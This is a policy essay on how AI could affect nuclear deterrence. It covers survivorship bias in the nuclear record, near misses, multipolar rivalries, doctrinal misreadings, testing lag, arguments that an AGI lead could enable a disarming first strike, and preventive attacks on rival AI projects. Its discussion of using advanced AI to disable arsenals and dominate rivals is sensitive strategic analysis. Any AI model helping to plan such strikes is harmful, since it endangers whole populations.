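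If 70 calm years each carried a risk of 0.2 per cent and seven crisis years each carried a risk of 10 per cent, the chance of surviving all 77 would be about 42 per cent, close to the figure for a steady annual risk of 1 per cent. But most of the danger would lie in the seven crisis years. If the real record looks like this, AI could be harmless nearly all the time and still matter a great deal if it makes crises more frequent or harder to end.

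Another problem is that no one would be left to study a history that ended in human extinction. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes this point about physical disasters that would destroy the Earth. Observers exist only where no such disaster has happened, so their survival cannot show that such disasters are rare.

Nuclear war is a less extreme case because it would probably leave survivors, some of whom might write about deterrence. Suppose that only one in ten nuclear wars would leave anyone able to do so. Among histories with such a writer, the chance of 77 peaceful years rises to 99 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and to 73 per cent if it is 2 per cent. The person from 1949 should then be only about 58 per cent confident in the lower risk, instead of 81 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right, but most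 would accept that it matters less the more people would survive a nuclear war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a "statistical near-certainty" that deterrence will fail in the long run. That holds if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of failure reaches 50 per cent after about 690 years. But if the risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every 50 years, the chance of deterrence ever failing would be only about 7 per cent. The chance of eventual failure therefore depends on whether new technology raises or lowers the yearly risk, and past survival cannot show which it will do.

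### Caution, design or luck?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz attributed the avoidance of nuclear war to leaders' caution, arguing that they need only a simple calculation to see that such a war would ruin them. In 1988 he wrote that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero" (quoted in Zatsepina, 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). Officials such as Harold Brown credited systems designed with separate sensors and people who had the authority to overrule a computer.

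Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why design may not be enough to prevent accidents. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody planned for. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure causes the next before anyone understands the first. Extra safety devices can make this worse because they add parts.

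Scott Sagan applied the idea to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely sided with Perrow. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for war instead, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer in a car stopped them on the runway.

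The French scholar Benoît Pelopidas thinks luck should have a larger place in explanations of the Cold War record. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) notes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck's role but that scholarship has not accounted for it. He thinks scholars suffer from a "survivability bias". His earlier article *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

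It is hard to say how much of an outcome was luck. The Armed Forces Journal gives the example of two drivers who neglect their brakes. Both cars' brakes fail, but a child steps out in front of only one. The drivers behaved identically, so the difference in outcome was luck. The equivalent test for a nuclear near miss is whether the same people and equipment would have coped in slightly worse conditions.

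The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mostly pass that test, because several officers could see that the data did not agree. The submarine incident of 27 October 1962 does much worse. American warships were harassing a Soviet submarine, and by one crew member's account its captain wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him. Historians dispute the details.

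A historian writing in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* complains that prominent scholars have told him they already know enough about why there has been no thermonuclear war. His complaint applies fairly to both camps. The evidence probably best supports a mixture of explanations, in which caution made officers and leaders look for reasons not to fire and design often supplied those reasons.

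The lesson for AI depends on what kept the nuclear peace during the Cold War. If it was caution, AI is dangerous mainly when it convinces a leader that a nuclear war could be won. If it was well-designed checks, the danger is in replacing them with software whose failures nobody has yet seen. If it was luck, the record gives no reason to expect the peace to last once AI is involved.

### Nine nuclear states and 36 pairs

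Much of deterrence theory grew out of one rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were the only pair of nuclear-armed states in 1949. There were 10 pairs by 1964, and there have been 36 since 2006, when North Korea's first test brought the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

Most pairs of nuclear-armed states, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that would lead them to fight, with or without AI. At least five pairs do have serious disputes: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and China. If each of these five had an independent 0.2 per cent risk of nuclear war a year, the chance of at least one such war over 25 years would be about 22 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single pair.

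The sceptic can answer that the world has already lived with all 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states for 20 years, so the number alone is not a new reason to worry. But AI might change how far a move in one rivalry spreads to the others. American satellites that search for Chinese launchers can search for Russian ones too. If China responds by building more missiles, India may feel less safe, and then Pakistan may too.

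More nuclear states also make a disarming strike harder. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a two-power nuclear order giving way to a more volatile three-power one. More rivalries do create more chances for an accident. But a state that used most of its warheads against one rival would be exposed to the other, and an attack on an ally might draw in other nuclear states.

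Nuclear states also differ from one another. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many newer nuclear powers have personalist regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do less to restrain the leader's biases, such as unjustified confidence in one's own judgement (the "illusion of validity"). The Cold War record is some comfort, since Stalin and Mao were hardly restrained by institutions and neither used the bomb. But they did not have today's options for automation. Iskander Rehman recounts in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that North Korea stated in 2022 that a nuclear strike would be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

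### Do rivals mean the same thing by deterrence?

Zatsepina explains that the Russian term for strategic deterrence, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer in meaning to "strategic restraining" than to a threat of retaliation. It covers active steps to hold an opponent back in peace and war, combining nuclear threats with conventional weapons and information operations. Under its 2024 doctrine, Russia also aims to keep the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

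She fears that software built on one idea of deterrence will misread a state that acts on another. A Western program might, for example, classify an early dispersal of Russian missiles as preparation for an attack when Moscow meant it as a warning. Russian software could make the opposite mistake. In 2021 a group of Russian defence ministry experts said that AI should definitely help analyse the situation for decisions about strategic nuclear forces, but that officials should make the final decision.

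Zatsepina's study is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in its nuclear forces. The gap she describes is also older than AI, since Western analysts have long misread Moscow without it. AI would make the gap worse by hiding a mistaken assumption in a score that looks objective. It might also help, if analysts trained a program on Russian doctrine and used it to challenge their own interpretation. Zatsepina doubts such benefits because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. That is a good objection to systems that rivals would share, but a government can study its rival without the rival's trust.

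### A technology that enters every system

Most earlier inventions changed one part of the nuclear balance. AI could affect warning, tracking, planning, cyberattack and conventional strike within the same few years. A state that could counter any one of these changes might not be able to counter them all at once.

Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret laboratories. Rehman worries that important military advances could happen without the US government knowing, which would make arms control harder. Cold War treaties relied on each side knowing the other's arsenal in detail.

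The main reply is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to change how organisations work, because people had to adapt everything around the new technology. Computers may be the closest precedent. They entered warning systems, missile guidance and war planning over several decades, and deterrence survived. Yet they also caused some of the worst false alarms, so the precedent is stronger evidence that deterrence will probably hold than that the transition will be free of danger.

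### Can doctrine and testing keep up?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says a "window of vulnerability" opens when AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the states it threatens can adapt. He expects armed forces to absorb even a sudden breakthrough slowly, because they have to test it, rewrite doctrine and change their bureaucracies. That delay would slow both an attacker and the state that needs to respond.

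Doctrine lagged behind technology in the Cold War too. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but the superpowers did not set up a hotline until 1963 or agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The Cuban missile crisis happened in 1962, before either measure was in place. The superpowers survived that delay, but this is weak evidence that a similar delay with AI would be safe.

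AI makes the lag harder to manage because the software keeps changing, whereas a missile can stay in service for 50 years and behave much the same throughout. If testers need two years to approve a program and developers replace it every six months, the approved version will be four releases old. Commanders can then use the old version, which is safer but may leave them behind a rival, or a newer one that nobody has fully tested.

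AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites scarce training data and the risk of manipulation as reasons to expect the safer choice for nuclear decisions themselves. Those reasons are weaker for intelligence analysis, where data is plentiful and commanders already want faster results.

### The argument from a very large lead

Some make the more radical argument that a state with a large enough lead in AI could end the nuclear balance altogether, rather than just make it less steady. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

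Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, examine the argument without endorsing it. It has four premises:

- One state reaches AGI well before its rivals.
- It can turn this into new weapons and sensors before they catch up.
- Those weapons can disable a nuclear arsenal. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, imagines sensors that find the weapons and billions of tiny drones that disable them.
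- The leading state would be willing to use this power, or to threaten to.

If all four premises hold, that state could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the third fails, the winner of the AI race would not "rule the world". It could still win more proxy wars, since nuclear threats are hard to believe when the homeland is not at stake. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether the third premise holds. Nuclear weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to a network, but the systems that carry launch orders might be open to attack.

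Pimpale offers a mechanism for the second and third premises that does not require superintelligence. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the moral taboo on nuclear use. He thinks cost has been the obstacle. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so building missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, stopping them would be cheaper.

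Pimpale's own figures make this look difficult. AI would have to make the interceptor a hundred times cheaper, but he predicts only a tenfold fall in costs, which would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and bought-in parts. He argues, plausibly, that much of the price of parts also reflects engineering labour, but cutting that cost would require the whole supply chain to automate.

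The length of the lead is another weak point. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer analysis, estimates that a state would need two to five years to build the forces after gaining a sufficient lead, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale expects the gap to grow as AI speeds up its own development and governments guard their secrets better.

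Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any state could get far enough ahead in AI to gain a decisive advantage. A slight lead may not be enough, and a rival that falls further behind can steal the leading model. They write that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would keep out a determined state.

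### Secret, untested and all at once

Even a state that got far ahead would need several breakthroughs to arrive together, and each would have to work the first time. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each of Pimpale's six requirements, it would have a 53 per cent chance of meeting them all. The requirements are not really independent, because one very capable AI might deliver all six. But they could also fail together if that AI were wrong about something basic.

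An attacker can hide its software, but it also needs hardware that it probably cannot hide. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects, but they would notice an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile defence. Pimpale's plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in space, compared with 44 American interceptors on the ground today. He suggests that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data centre, but admits that a single spy could ruin the plan.

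An attacker could instead build openly and rely on the threat, but that would give the rival years to respond, and some responses are cheap. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in beforehand by agents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly concludes that a large lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify trying. It also raises the possibility that the side in the lead could take power in steps too small to provoke retaliation. But nuclear states have historically been hard to coerce. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it do much that it doesn't want to.

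People have said before that mutual assured destruction was ending. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 suggested that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile could destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that mutual assured destruction was coming to an end, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they repeated the warning 17 years later. When the United States did have a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept such a war.

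### Attacking before the lead arrives

A state that fears falling behind may act before it knows whether the argument is right. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and regard it as a form of deterrence.

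A rough calculation shows when such an attack would look worthwhile. Suppose the lagging state rates the harm from a nuclear war at 100 and the harm from domination by its rival at 50. Suppose also that attacking the rival's data centres has a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, which gives an expected harm of 10. If the attack is certain to stop the project, it is worthwhile when the chance of domination without it exceeds 20 per cent. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

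Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why governments might hold back. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not work, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to start a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

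A rival may not be able to see that moment, though. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and Rehman doubts that anything comparable will reveal the first superintelligence. A government might therefore miss the moment, or attack because of a breakthrough that had not happened. Preventive attack also works best early, before the target has trained the systems that matter, when the evidence is weakest.

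The lagging state could try to protect its deterrent instead. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might pre-delegate launch authority, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps sending it a coded signal to wait. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and risk a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would all make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, and a frightened government could adopt them years before any rival had the capability it feared.

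A treaty would be safer, but the leading state has little reason to sign one that helps only its rival, and could violate it later. Pimpale proposes that the leading state put up collateral, such as missile designs or a recent AI model, which the rival would receive if the leader cheated. The rival would still have to detect the cheating with weaker AI than the leader's.
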